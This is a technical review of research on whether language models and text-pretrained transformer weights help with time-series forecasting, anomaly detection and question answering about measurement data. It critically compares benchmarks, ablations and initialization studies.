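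One test compared copying earlier readings with six pretrained models, including Chronos and TimesFM, on 135 simulated chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. Each method received 512 readings and predicted the next 300. Copying had a lower average error than all six models and needed about a millionth of Chronos's computation. On real ECGs, its mean absolute error over 50 steps was 0.624, compared with 0.684 for the best pretrained model, Moirai 2.0, although Moirai had a lower squared error. Chronos beat copying when the context was short, partly because Chronos can continue a local trend. Copying also assumes that the future will resemble the past, so it works poorly when a series' level keeps drifting.

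The theory behind the result gives a rate of improvement. With a longer context $L$, the best earlier match gets closer, and the one-step error falls roughly as

$$e\propto L^{-1/d},$$

where $d$ is the fractal dimension of the set of states that the system visits. For $d=2$, halving the error takes four times as much context; for $d=5$, it takes 32 times as much. Other researchers had already found that the error of language models on physical systems falls as a power of the context length. Copying produces the same kind of curve, which makes it a plausible explanation for what the language models do, though Zhang and Gilpin tested only models built for time series.

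If the explanation is right, text pretraining transfers a general skill to measurements that has little to do with language. A transformer could learn this skill from any data with repeated patterns, and a few lines of code can reproduce much of it.

### Recent models against time-series models

In *GIFT-Eval-CTX*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) put digits into the prompts of two much newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. They took 10,000 forecasting problems from GIFT-Eval's test data and asked for between 30 and 900 future values. The table gives MASE on GIFT-Eval's scale, where the seasonal naive forecast, a simple form of copying, scores 1. TimesFM-3 is a time-series foundation model, a forecaster pretrained on many time series.

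| Forecaster, given past readings only | 30–60 steps | 480–600 steps | 720–900 steps | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 0.750 | 0.795 | 0.823 | 0.780 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.851 | 1.071 | 1.049 | 0.953 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.967 | 1.325 | 1.206 | 1.109 |

All four time-series models in the test beat both language models at every horizon. They did so even though Liu and colleagues had removed the problems that best suited leading time-series models, keeping only those on which these models had an average error of at least 10% of the range of the future values.

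The language models did poorly partly because they often returned the wrong number of values. GPT-5.6 Sol returned the requested number in only about 40% of its medium and long forecasts, and Claude Opus 4.8 in about 2%, even though the prompt stated the length twice and included an instruction to check it. Liu and colleagues cut off extra values and padded short answers, so the long-horizon scores reflect these length errors as well as forecasting errors. On the short forecasts, where nearly every answer had the right length, GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly better than the seasonal naive forecast but worse than the time-series models.

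Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol in June, so the comparison leaves out models from the second half of the year. But its results are consistent with the survey by Xu and colleagues, who find no established advantage for language models in extrapolating numbers.

### Reading statistics off the digits

Forecasting by copying doesn't require a model to know much about the series. Questions about its properties are a different test. Feng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Perception from Description*, built a benchmark called Metric-QA from 2,000 real series, half with one channel and half with several. Each question asks for one number that ordinary code can calculate exactly, such as the median or the correlation between each reading and the next. The prompt explains how to compute it, but the model has no calculator or code. An answer with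 error $e$ scores

$$\exp\left(-\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is a tolerance set for each statistic. An exact answer scores 1, and one that is off by $\sigma$ scores 0.61.

GPT-5.4-nano had the highest average score among the models that read digits, at 0.244. It came within 25% of the right value on 31% of the questions, and on 21% of the questions about several channels. Qwen3-14B scored 0.208 and Qwen3-4B scored 0.169. These are all small or cheap models, and the test included no leading models, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do.

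The questions also test both reading and mental arithmetic. Some ask how much of the variation across all channels a single underlying factor explains, which hardly anyone could work out without a computer. When a series was too long to fit in memory, Feng, Xie and colleagues gave the text-only models only some of the readings, from every second one down to every sixteenth. This can change the right answer to a question about, for example, the correlation between neighbouring readings.

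Their own model, CGTime, builds on Qwen3-4B but receives the signal through an encoder, and they trained it on questions of this kind. It scored 0.288, and its score barely dropped on series with several channels. Since both the input and the training changed, the gain over Qwen3-4B could come from either or both. Even CGTime came within 25% of the correct answer on only about a third of the questions.

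Some benchmarks are easier than they look because models can guess some answers from the wording of the questions. GPT-4o scored 73.8% on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions from the TSQA benchmark. When Feng, Xie and colleagues gave it only the questions, without the series of readings, it still scored 53.3%. The readings therefore added only about 20 percentage points.

### Further training on series written as text

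Fine-tuning results suggest that models read digits poorly because they have had too little practice, rather than because digits are a bad format. *TimeBraid* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) collects scores on TSAQA, another question benchmark. Without training on the benchmark, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 82% of the multiple-choice questions about a series' general character, but only 53% of the true-or-false questions about anomalies, where guessing gives about 50%. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, rose from 55% to 91% on the anomaly questions after LoRA fine-tuning on the benchmark's training questions. Qwen3-0.6B reached 84%.

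So a small language model can learn to find anomalies without a sensor encoder, at least in series like those it trained on. The scores don't include a run without the series, so we can't tell how much the models learned about the questions rather than the series.

In *Thoth*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) took a more general approach. They continued training two Qwen3 models on only 26.6 million tokens, less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the text used for Olmo 3. They generated artificial series, had GPT-5.2 describe each one from its values and a plot, and trained the models to convert between series and descriptions in both directions. They also included material from two forecasting textbooks, and some ordinary text to keep the models from forgetting their other skills.

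Lin and colleagues report that the resulting models clearly outperformed the Qwen3 models they started from, and some larger ones, on several question benchmarks. The new models also learned new tasks better from few examples. These gains suggest that text pretraining had left a gap in the models' handling of series, which just 26.6 million tokens of further training could narrow. Nobody trained a randomly initialised copy on the same tokens, so it is unknown whether the earlier language pretraining is the reason so little data was needed.

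The descriptions are a weak point because any series that GPT-5.2 misread put a mistake into the training data. Feng, Xie and colleagues criticise this way of making labels in general. They instead calculate the facts with code and use the language model only to put them into words.

### Series that come with a description

Language pretraining ought to help most when important information is available only in words. For example, a grid operator may know that a factory will close next week, which past load data can't reveal. *Context is Key* (2024), by Andrew Williams and colleagues, is a benchmark for such cases. Each task pairs a time series with written context, and a good forecast requires both.

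Wang and colleagues report scores using a variant of CRPS, so lower is better. The columns group tasks by the kind of information in the text, and a task can appear in more than one column.

| Model | All tasks | About the future | About the past | About causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.110 | 0.036 | 0.142 | 0.252 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.145 | 0.049 | 0.116 | 0.414 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.277 | 0.212 | 0.173 | 0.553 |
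| Moirai-2, without the text | 0.288 | 0.366 | 0.119 | 0.435 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.344 | 0.283 | 0.195 | 0.562 |

The better language models beat Moirai-2, a time-series model that never receives the text, by a wide margin overall. Most of that margin comes from text about the future. With text about the past, GPT-5.4 performs about as well as Moirai-2, and Gemini 2.5 Flash performs worse. With causal information, GPT-5.4 is only slightly ahead. Qwen2.5-7B performs worse than Moirai-2 overall despite having more information, so accepting text as input is not enough to outperform a time-series model.

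*TSFM Meets LLM* (2026) notes that the benchmark deliberately provides too little history for a good numerical forecast. The benchmark therefore mainly measures whether a model understands the text and can act on it. Small differences between scores also mean little, because *TSFM Meets LLM* reports 0.265 for the time-series model Chronos-2, while Wang and colleagues report 0.295. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-5.4-mini and Moirai-2.

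The advantage was smaller on CAF, a set of 904 forecasts with informative scenarios, where GPT-5.4 had a normalised CRPS of 0.233 and Moirai, again without the text, had 0.275. Wang and colleagues also made a test called Ctrl-F, in which one history has several artificial futures, each with its own written condition. They checked whether a model's forecast was closest to the future that matched the condition it had received. GPT-4o succeeded 60% of the time and GPT-5.4 51%, compared with one in three by chance, so even these models often failed to turn a clear instruction into the right numbers. A newer benchmark, *Dr-CiK* (2026), also requires models to research the context.

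In most of these comparisons only the language model has the text, so the results cannot separate its skill with words from the value of the information in the text. Liu and colleagues made a better comparison by running the same language models with and without the context. Their context is a structured list of facts that an automated system extracted from the actual future values and checked with code. It gives the lowest and highest future values, the overall trend, and the timing and size of particular events.

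With these hints, GPT-5.6 Sol's error fell from 0.953 to 0.565 and Claude Opus 4.8's from 1.109 to 0.781. How much a hint helped depended on its type. When Liu and colleagues supplied only the hints about particular events, GPT-5.6 Sol's error fell by two-thirds, from 0.890 to 0.294, on series with a lasting change of level. On series with a change in the seasonal pattern, it fell only from 0.975 to 0.914, and it rose on the longest of those forecasts. Moving a stretch of numbers up or down is simple, but widening a daily cycle requires changing hundreds of values consistently.

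Claude Opus 4.8 also had trouble with a simple numerical limit. The prompt gave the exact range in the original units and required every value to stay within it, but only 60% of Claude's forecasts matched that range to within a small tolerance, compared with 97% of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A real forecaster would never have hints this accurate, so the gains are closer to an upper limit than to what a user could expect. The time-series models received no hints, and Liu and colleagues did not test a simple script that adjusts a time-series model's forecast to fit the stated range, so some of the improvement might not need a language model.

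### Reasoning or prior knowledge in health data

Language models learn many medical facts from text, such as which blood pressure counts as low. In *HEARTS*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ask whether the models reason about health recordings or rely on such facts and on surface patterns. Their benchmark has 110 tasks from 16 datasets, including sleep recordings, glucose readings, muscle signals and coughs. Because some recordings have more than a million readings, in the main experiments they stored the data in files and had the 16 models analyse it with Python code instead of putting the digits in the prompt.

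The table compares the best language model with a naive baseline and published specialist models on four types of task. The specialist scores cover only some of the tasks, so the gaps are approximate.

| Type of task | Naive baseline | Best language model | Specialist models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating an event | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Classifying a physiological state | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Inferring a person's condition | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
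| Following a patient over several visits | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

These results suggest that the models' success depends largely on prior knowledge. Models did well when a task had an explicit threshold, such as a blood pressure of 65 for hypotension, or fitted common sense, such as people moving about less during the COVID pandemic. They did badly on raw muscle signals, for which there is no familiar rule. When they had no medical threshold to apply, they did little better than random guessing at inferring a person's condition. When forecasting, they mostly copied earlier stretches with some noise added, drew straight lines or took averages, much like the simple strategies described above.

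This evidence is indirect, because applying a known threshold to a recording is a form of reasoning, and often the one a doctor would use. A sharper test would be to state an unusual threshold in the question and check whether the answer changes to match. In one side experiment, Li and colleagues changed the recordings instead. For six groups of tasks, they added a second signal that should have helped. The models often did no better, and sometimes did worse, either because they didn't use the extra signal or because it interfered with their answers.

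With six unusual tasks excluded, scores also fell as recordings became longer and sampling rates higher. Scores were only weakly related to a model's general capability. The models could use code in these tests, so the difficulty of writing out long strings of digits cannot explain the results. On ten tasks with fewer than 1,000 readings, Li and colleagues put the digits directly into the prompts of Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast. Both models scored almost the same as with code, and worse when given a plot.

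## Language-model layers inside forecasting models

A developer can turn a language model into a forecasting model by keeping its middle layers and training a new layer on either side of them. The first new layer turns patches of readings into vectors, and the second turns the final vectors into a forecast. The input is much shorter than the same readings written as digits, but the model no longer reads them as text, so any benefit from language pretraining has to come from what the middle layers learned.

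### The Frozen Pretrained Transformer

Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, took GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and froze its attention and feed-forward layers. They trained only the input layer, the output layer, the vectors that mark each token's position, and the layer normalisation, which rescales a vector $x$ at several points in the network:

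$$\text{LN}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$. Training changes only $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which strengthen some entries and weaken others. In an image task, the trained parts made up 0.086% of the model's 124 million weights. Lu and colleagues named the result the Frozen Pretrained Transformer. Its tokens can exchange information only through attention, so the model had to relate the parts of an image to each other through connections that GPT-2 had learned from text.

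The frozen language model was tested on seven tasks: recalling a string of bits, combining two strings of bits, working out nested list operations, recognising handwritten digits, classifying small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, classifying the same photographs in grey one pixel at a time, and predicting how a protein folds. On the first of the two photograph tasks, it classified 68.2% correctly, compared with 61.7% for a frozen GPT-2 with random weights. The random version also did worse on five other tasks, and both models solved the bit-combining task perfectly.

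Not all of that gap came from what GPT-2 had learned about sequences. In another control, Lu and colleagues drew each layer's weights at random, with the same mean and spread as the pretrained ones. That raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 91.7% to 97.2%, close to the language model's 98.0%, but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 56.5%. With only the output layer trained, the language model reached 25% on CIFAR-10. Training the other small parts added 43 percentage points, more than the 6.5 from pretraining.

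None of the seven tasks used a sensor stream. The closest task gave the model photographs as sequences of 1,024 pixel brightness values. On that task, the language model scored 38.6% and the random model scored 36.1%.

Lu and colleagues also reported that the frozen model performed about as well as transformers trained in full on each task. In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) showed that this result depended on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Lu and colleagues had used 0.001 for nearly everything, just below the point where fully trained versions of GPT-2 stop learning properly. Rothermel and colleagues tried rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 on four of the tasks, used separate validation data to choose the best one, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They also fixed a bug that had cut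 the list problems short.

| Version of GPT-2 | List operations | Digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Frozen, language weights | 46.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| Fully trained from random weights | 57.6% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Fully trained from language weights | 56.3% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

Freezing hurt performance on every task except digits. Language weights outperformed random ones when both were frozen, but with full training their advantage remained large only on the pixel task. The table also shows how much worse a randomly initialized network performs when frozen than when fully trained.

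### Three forecasters built this way

In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) examined three popular time-series forecasters that contain language-model layers.

OneFitsAll, also known as GPT4TS, is the closest to the Frozen Pretrained Transformer. It rescales each series, cuts it into patches and passes them through a linear layer into GPT-2. The attention and feed-forward layers stay frozen, while the layer normalisation and position vectors are trainable. A final linear layer turns GPT-2's output into the whole forecast at once.

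Time-LLM uses LLaMA, a much larger language model, and leaves it completely frozen. To make patches look more like words, it first builds a small set of prototypes, each a mixture of word vectors from LLaMA's vocabulary. It then compares each patch with the prototypes. If $q$ is a vector computed from the patch, and $k_j$ and $v_j$ are vectors computed from prototype $j$, the input to LLaMA is

$$z=\sum_j a_j v_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_i e^{q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}},$$

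where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The weights $a_j$ add up to 1, so every patch enters LLaMA as an average of vectors derived from words. The hope is that a rising patch will end up near words for rising. Time-LLM also adds a written prompt that describes the dataset and gives some statistics of the series.

CALF treats each channel, rather than each patch, as a token. It has two branches, both based on GPT-2. One compares the channels with word vectors, much as Time-LLM does, and sends the result through a frozen model. The other feeds the series itself to a model adapted with LoRA. Extra terms in the training loss penalize differences between the branches, but only the second produces the final forecast.

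### Taking the language model out

Tan and colleagues either removed the language model from each forecaster, connecting the input layers directly to the output layer, or replaced it with a single attention layer or a single transformer block. They trained the new layers from random weights along with the rest of the forecaster. Seven of their thirteen datasets come from sensors or meters: four record electrical transformers, and the others record weather, road traffic and electricity use. The other six datasets include influenza cases, exchange rates and cash withdrawals. They used two error measures on each dataset, which gives 26 comparisons for each forecaster.

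| | Time-LLM | CALF | OneFitsAll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three replacements beat the language model | 26 of 26 | 22 of 26 | 19 of 26 |
| Deletion alone beat the language model | 16, with 1 tie | 18, with 1 tie | 13, with 2 ties |
| Weights with the language model | 6,642 million | 180 million | 86 million |
| Weights after deletion | 0.2 million | 8 million | 4 million |
| Training time with the language model | 3,003 minutes | 12 minutes | 152 minutes |
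| Training time after deletion | 1.9 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 16 minutes |

The sizes and times are for the weather data. The second row is a count from the published scores, which are rounded.

The first row overstates the case against the language models, because each had to beat the best of three replacements. If all four versions were equally good, the best of the three replacements would still win three-quarters of the comparisons by chance, or 19.5 out of 26. OneFitsAll's result is therefore what chance alone would produce, and its almost even record against deletion is consistent with that. The evidence shows no clear benefit or harm from using GPT-2 in OneFitsAll. Time-LLM lost all 26 comparisons, which is much harder to attribute to chance. A single transformer block trained from scratch beat Time-LLM's 6.6-billion-weight language model in 19 comparisons, lost in 5 and tied in 2.

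The language models slow these forecasting models down. Deleting LLaMA cut Time-LLM's training time from more than two days to about two minutes. Time-LLM took on average 28 times as long to make forecasts as its replacements, OneFitsAll took 2.3 times as long, and CALF 1.2 times.

Three further tests checked for a benefit that average accuracy might hide. In the first, Tan and colleagues replaced CALF's GPT-2 weights with random ones and trained it on eight datasets. The random version had the lowest error in 8 of 16 comparisons and the standard one in 3. However, training updated all the weights in the random version but only the LoRA additions in the standard one. With both backbones frozen, the pretrained one did better in 14 of 16 comparisons, by about 3% at most. As in the image tasks, text-trained layers are somewhat better than random ones when frozen, but ordinary training can make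 up the difference.

The second test shuffled the past readings. If the language model helped Time-LLM use the order of the readings, shuffling should raise Time-LLM's error more than that of the versions without a language model. On ETTh1, one of the transformer datasets, a complete shuffle raised Time-LLM's error by 52% and the other versions' by 50% to 56%. Tan and colleagues conclude that the language models are no more sensitive to order than their replacements. Most of their results support this, but on the influenza data Time-LLM's error rose by 99% and the other versions' by 73% to 77%.

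In the third test, the forecasting models had only 10% of the training data, a setting in which pretraining often helps. CALF did better without its language model in 12 of 14 comparisons. Time-LLM did better than the version without LLaMA in 7 comparisons, worse in 6 and the same in 1. Time-LLM's scores came from its developers' paper, which often reports lower errors than Tan and colleagues could reproduce, so they may overstate its accuracy.

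### What removing a component can show

Deleting a component and retraining the rest measures whether a task needs that component when the others are present, but not what the component contains. The remaining layers can learn to compensate for the deletion, and sometimes they have little to compensate for. Without GPT-2, OneFitsAll is essentially two linear layers in a row, which predict each future value as a weighted sum of past readings. If that is enough to forecast a dataset well, testing on that dataset can't show that any backbone is useful.

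Tan and colleagues' results therefore justify leaving the language model out of these forecasters for data like theirs. The results don't show that text-trained layers are useless for measurement data. Tan and colleagues say they don't mean to rule out language models for time series, and they suggest using them for tasks that combine time series with text.

A drop in accuracy after deleting GPT-2 would also be ambiguous, because the deletion removes many layers along with the pretraining and, in some designs, the only part that can read a prompt. To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers need to compare the pretrained model with a randomly initialised copy whose weights are equally free to change during training.

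### Pseudo-alignment

*Understanding Why Large Language Models Can Be Ineffective in Time Series Analysis* (Zheng, Yue and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation for the missing benefit. Designs such as Time-LLM assume that patches can be mapped into the region of vector space where the language model represents words, so that its knowledge of words applies to them. Zheng, Yue and colleagues compared the patch and word vectors before and after they passed through GPT-2 and found that only their averages came to match. The patch vectors moved to the centre of the word vectors but kept their own internal arrangement, which the researchers call pseudo-alignment.

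Part of their evidence comes from two-dimensional maps of vectors with hundreds of entries, and such maps can distort distances. Another part is a test of the forecast errors $e_t$ using the Durbin–Watson statistic,

$$D=\frac{\sum_t (e_t-e_{t-1})^2}{\sum_t e_t^2}\approx 2(1-r),$$

where $r$ is the correlation between one error and the next. A value of 2 means no correlation, which they take as a sign that the model has captured the pattern over time. On ETTh1, OneFitsAll scored 0.321 with GPT-2 and 0.338 with a linear layer in its place. These correspond to correlations of 0.84 and 0.83, so the difference is tiny. Errors within one long forecast also tend to be correlated even when the model is good, because an unexpected change affects many later steps.

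The same group then suggested a cause in *Lifting Manifolds to Mitigate Pseudo-Alignment in LLM4TS* (2025). Zheng, Xu and colleagues start from the cone effect, a known tendency of language models to crowd all their vectors into a narrow range of directions. The cosine similarity between patches and words was close to 0 before they passed through GPT-2 and above 0.9 afterwards. Only 21 independent directions captured 99% of the variation among patch vectors, while word vectors needed 712 of a possible 768.

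Suppose patches and words vary around centres $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$, in $m$ and $n$ directions, with variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ in each direction. Their expected similarity is roughly

$$\frac{\mu_x\cdot\mu_y}{\sqrt{\lVert\mu_x\rVert^2+m\sigma_x^2}\;\sqrt{\lVert\mu_y\rVert^2+n\sigma_y^2}}.$$

If $m$ is small, the patches vary little, and the model can make them similar to words just by moving their centre. For example, suppose the centre has length 1 and the patches have a variance of 0.01 in each direction. This variation divides the similarity by 1.1 if there are 21 directions and by 1.8 if there are 224, so moving the centre raises the similarity much less in the second case.

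This argument has a gap, because the formula depends on the total variation, $m\sigma_x^2$, and not on the number of directions. Spreading the same variation over ten times as many directions would not change the result. The figure of 21 is also weaker evidence about time series than it seems, because each patch held 16 readings, and a linear layer can't turn 16 numbers into vectors that vary in more than 16 independent directions. The position vectors may account for the rest.

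Their fix, TimeSUP, picks the word prototypes most similar to each patch and uses two small networks to blend them with the patch before passing the result to GPT-2. This raised the number of directions from 21 to 224. Patches and words then remained visibly separate inside GPT-2, with a similarity of about 0.66 in the last layer. Zheng, Xu and colleagues added TimeSUP to five forecasters, and the mean squared error fell by an average of about 11% on the influenza data and 2% on ETTh1. The influenza dataset has only 966 weekly readings, so the larger gain comes from very little data.

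They also report that forecasts became significantly worse when they gave the attention or normalisation layers random weights, which suggests that GPT-2's pretrained weights contribute something once TimeSUP is in place. But TimeSUP also adds trainable layers, and a stricter test would compare against a forecaster with those layers and no GPT-2. Tan and colleagues' experiments, which replaced GPT-2 in OneFitsAll with small networks, give an idea of how well such models can do. Their best replacement had a mean squared error of 0.417 on ETTh1 and 1.763 on influenza, while OneFitsAll with TimeSUP scored 0.412 and 1.885. The scores come from separate experiments, so the comparison is imprecise, but TimeSUP seems to have brought the language model roughly level with the small networks rather than clearly ahead of them.

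### A much larger test

Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) reply in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* that the earlier experiments were too small to reveal the benefit. Earlier researchers usually trained a forecaster on one dataset and tested it on later readings from the same dataset, which gives broad pretraining little chance to help. Some forecasters also kept only the first few layers of the language model. For instance, OneFitsAll uses six of GPT-2's twelve layers. This complaint doesn't apply to Time-LLM, which kept all of LLaMA.

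Qiu and colleagues collected 62 datasets with over 8 billion readings and trained forecasters on 55 of them together. They kept all twelve layers of GPT-2. They tested the forecasters on the other seven datasets and on unused parts of ten training datasets, using 512 past readings to predict the next 96 to 720 steps.

They compared two ways of connecting the series to GPT-2. Pre-alignment, which resembles Time-LLM, turns patches into mixtures of word vectors and keeps GPT-2 frozen. Post-alignment feeds the patches in directly and trains all of GPT-2. Both add a written prompt, which for ETTh1 describes the data as hourly readings that include oil temperature and gives the minimum, maximum and median of the past readings. They tested each design with GPT-2's pretrained weights, with random weights, and without GPT-2. The table shows the mean squared error, averaged over the datasets.

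| GPT-2 | Pre-alignment, familiar data | Pre-alignment, new data | Post-alignment, familiar data | Post-alignment, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.471 | 0.524 | 0.491 | 0.548 |
| Pretrained, no prompt | 0.488 | 0.673 | 0.511 | 0.626 |
| Random weights | 0.575 | 0.820 | 0.543 | 0.609 |
| Removed | 0.493 | 0.761 | 0.577 | 0.694 |

The pretrained version is the best in every column. It had the lowest squared error of the three versions on six of the seven new datasets with pre-alignment, and on five with post-alignment. This is the strongest evidence so far that a language backbone can help a forecasting model, and the benefit appears on data unlike the training data, as one would expect. It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from language pretraining.

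Under pre-alignment, pretrained weights beat random ones on all 17 datasets, but the random network was frozen. It did worse on average than no network at all, because it scrambled the patches and training could not correct it, so those 17 wins are weak evidence about pretraining. The comparison with removing GPT-2 is more useful. One complication is that, without GPT-2, nothing is left to read the prompt. When the prompt is left out, the pretrained model's advantage over removal shrinks from 0.237 to 0.088 on new data, and from 0.022 to 0.005 on familiar data. Most of the benefit therefore depends on a few facts that the rescaled patches lack, such as the sampling rate and the range of values. The ability to use a written description does come from language pretraining, but a small network might do as well if it received the same facts as numbers.

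Two datasets also dominate the average. Share data from the NASDAQ stock exchange account for about two-thirds of the advantage over removal on new data, and wind-power data account for most of the rest. The NASDAQ series have only 1,244 time steps, so a test that uses 512 past readings to forecast the next 720 can start at no more than 13 points, and those tests overlap almost completely.

Post-alignment provides the fairer control, because training could change every weight in both the pretrained and the random GPT-2. The pretrained one had the lower squared error on 12 of 17 datasets. Chance alone would produce 12 or more wins about 7% of the time. On new data its average error was 10% lower, but only 2% lower without the wind data. Qiu and colleagues also used one learning rate and one random seed throughout. The single learning rate is a serious weakness, because Rothermel and colleagues'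 findings suggest that pretrained and random networks may need different rates.

Besides GPT-2, a small model from 2019, Qiu and colleagues tried two versions of the newer Qwen3, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. Both had slightly higher errors than GPT-2 with pre-alignment and slightly lower errors with post-alignment. If knowledge gained from text were driving the results, models trained on far more text should have done clearly better. However, both Qwen3 models are still much smaller than leading language models.

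On new data, the pre-aligned model beat all five rivals on four of the seven datasets, but the rivals were not the strongest available. Three were time-series foundation models from 2024 (Chronos, Moirai and UniTS), which newer forecasters have since outperformed. The other two were forecasters based on language models and trained on 5% of the new data. The foundation models also did not receive the written descriptions.

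Qiu and colleagues' analysis of when GPT-2 helps may be more useful than the overall scores. They added a small router that sends each patch either through GPT-2 or around it. With pre-alignment, 84% of patches from a Beijing air-quality dataset went through GPT-2, compared with 14% from an electricity dataset. The router used GPT-2 more often for unfamiliar data and for series whose level drifts over time. On artificial series, the advantage of pretrained weights also grew with stronger drift. GPT-2 added little on steady daily cycles, which make up much of the older benchmarks.

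### Machine telemetry

Zheng, Yue and colleagues also tested language backbones on anomaly detection in readings from machines. Their five datasets contain telemetry from computer servers (SMD and PSM), a water-treatment plant (SWaT), and two NASA spacecraft missions (MSL and SMAP). The model learns to reconstruct stretches of readings, and software raises an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of anomalies found, and 100% is perfect. These are the scores for OneFitsAll:

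| Backbone | SMD | PSM | SWaT | MSL | SMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, language weights | 84.2% | 97.1% | 92.6% | 82.4% | 68.9% |
| GPT-2, random weights | 84.3% | 97.1% | 92.5% | 81.2% | 69.2% |
| One linear layer | 86.8% | 97.2% | 92.5% | 77.5% | 66.1% |
| None | 83.9% | 94.7% | 91.6% | 82.0% | 66.1% |

This experiment did have a matched control. The random version of GPT-2 had the same architecture as the pretrained one, and the attention and feed-forward layers stayed frozen in both, so pretraining was the only planned difference. It barely changed the average score, which was 85.0% with language weights and 84.9% with random ones. Both versions did better on average than the linear layer or no backbone, so the architecture may have helped a little. The experiment did not test a random network with all its layers trainable, but such a network would have needed to score only slightly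 higher than the frozen random one to overtake the language weights.

Across all four forecasters that Zheng, Yue and colleagues adapted to this task, the language model had the best or joint-best score in 3 of 20 cases. With six versions in each comparison, chance would give about the same number. Any text about pumps or servers in GPT-2's training data was unlikely to help, because OneFitsAll receives only rescaled numbers, without any indication of what they measure.

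## Language-trained weights against random weights as a starting point

The cleanest test of whether text-trained weights help is to train two copies of one model on the same time series, one starting from language-trained weights and the other from random weights, updating every weight in both. Researchers who have run this test agree that the language-trained copy usually learns faster at first, but disagree about whether the random copy eventually performs as well.

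### Measuring a head start in units of data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, proposed effective data transfer, the extra data that a random start needs to match a pretrained one. They pretrained transformers on English text and fine-tuned them on code in the programming language Python, then trained identical transformers on Python alone. When Python was scarce, the amount transferred followed a simple rule,

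$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}N^{\beta},$$

where $D_F$ is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and $N$ is the number of weights, not counting the vocabulary and position vectors. For text and Python, $k$ was 19,000, $\alpha$ was 0.18 and $\beta$ was 0.38.

For a model with 100 million weights, the rule gives a $D_T$ of about 250 million characters if the developer has one million characters of Python, and about 380 million if the developer has ten million. Pretraining is therefore equivalent to about 250 times the developer's own data in the first case but only about 38 times in the second.

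Pretraining could hurt performance when data was plentiful. The smallest models, with about a million weights, did better when trained from scratch once they had more than 100 million characters of Python. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification because the pretrained weights seemed unable to adapt fully, though they thought better tuning might have fixed it. Python is also closer to text than a voltage recording is, since its comments and function names contain English.

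In their 2026 experiments, Roger and colleagues report transfer as a ratio of training steps. If the language-trained copy reaches a given error after 100 steps and the random copy after 680, the factor is 6.8. Each step used 128 windows of 576 readings, so the 580-step difference is about 43 million readings. Their appendix defines $D_T$ as a difference, but the published factors only make sense as ratios. Both the ratio and the difference depend on the error level chosen for the comparison, and both become infinite if the random copy never reaches that level.

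### Opposite results with T5

The first large test was in *Chronos* (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the forecasting model of that name. Ansari and colleagues trained T5, a family of Google language models, on binned time series at four sizes from 20 million to 710 million weights, starting from either language-trained or random weights. At the two larger sizes, the models with language-trained weights were ahead early in training but finished with a higher training loss than those with random weights. On new forecasts from 42 datasets, the language-trained model at each size did about as well as three randomly initialized ones or slightly worse. Ansari and colleagues concluded that random weights might be the better choice.

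A year later, *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*, by Roland Riachi, Kashif Rasul and colleagues, reported the opposite for the same family of models. They trained T5 with 60, 220 and 770 million weights on LOTSA, a large public collection of time series, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They also varied the input, using single readings, readings combined with selected earlier ones, and bins. The language-trained copy finished with the lower validation loss in every case. The random copies levelled off while the language-trained ones kept improving, so below a certain loss the effective transfer was infinite, and Riachi and colleagues concluded that no amount of extra data would close the gap.

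Flan-T5, a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions, outperforms T5 on language tasks but was a worse starting point for forecasting. It did worse than random weights for the first 6 million tokens of time series and stayed behind plain T5 throughout. This fits the earlier finding that, when time series are written as digits, chat versions of language models forecast worse than versions with only text pretraining.

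There are good reasons to doubt that the random copies were trained as well as they could have been. The larger models finished with higher losses than the smaller ones, whereas Ansari and colleagues found that larger Chronos models had lower losses and forecast better. This suggests that Riachi and colleagues' large random models needed different training settings or more time. The random and language-trained copies also have the same architecture, so they can in principle represent the same functions, and a lasting gap between them must come from the training procedure.

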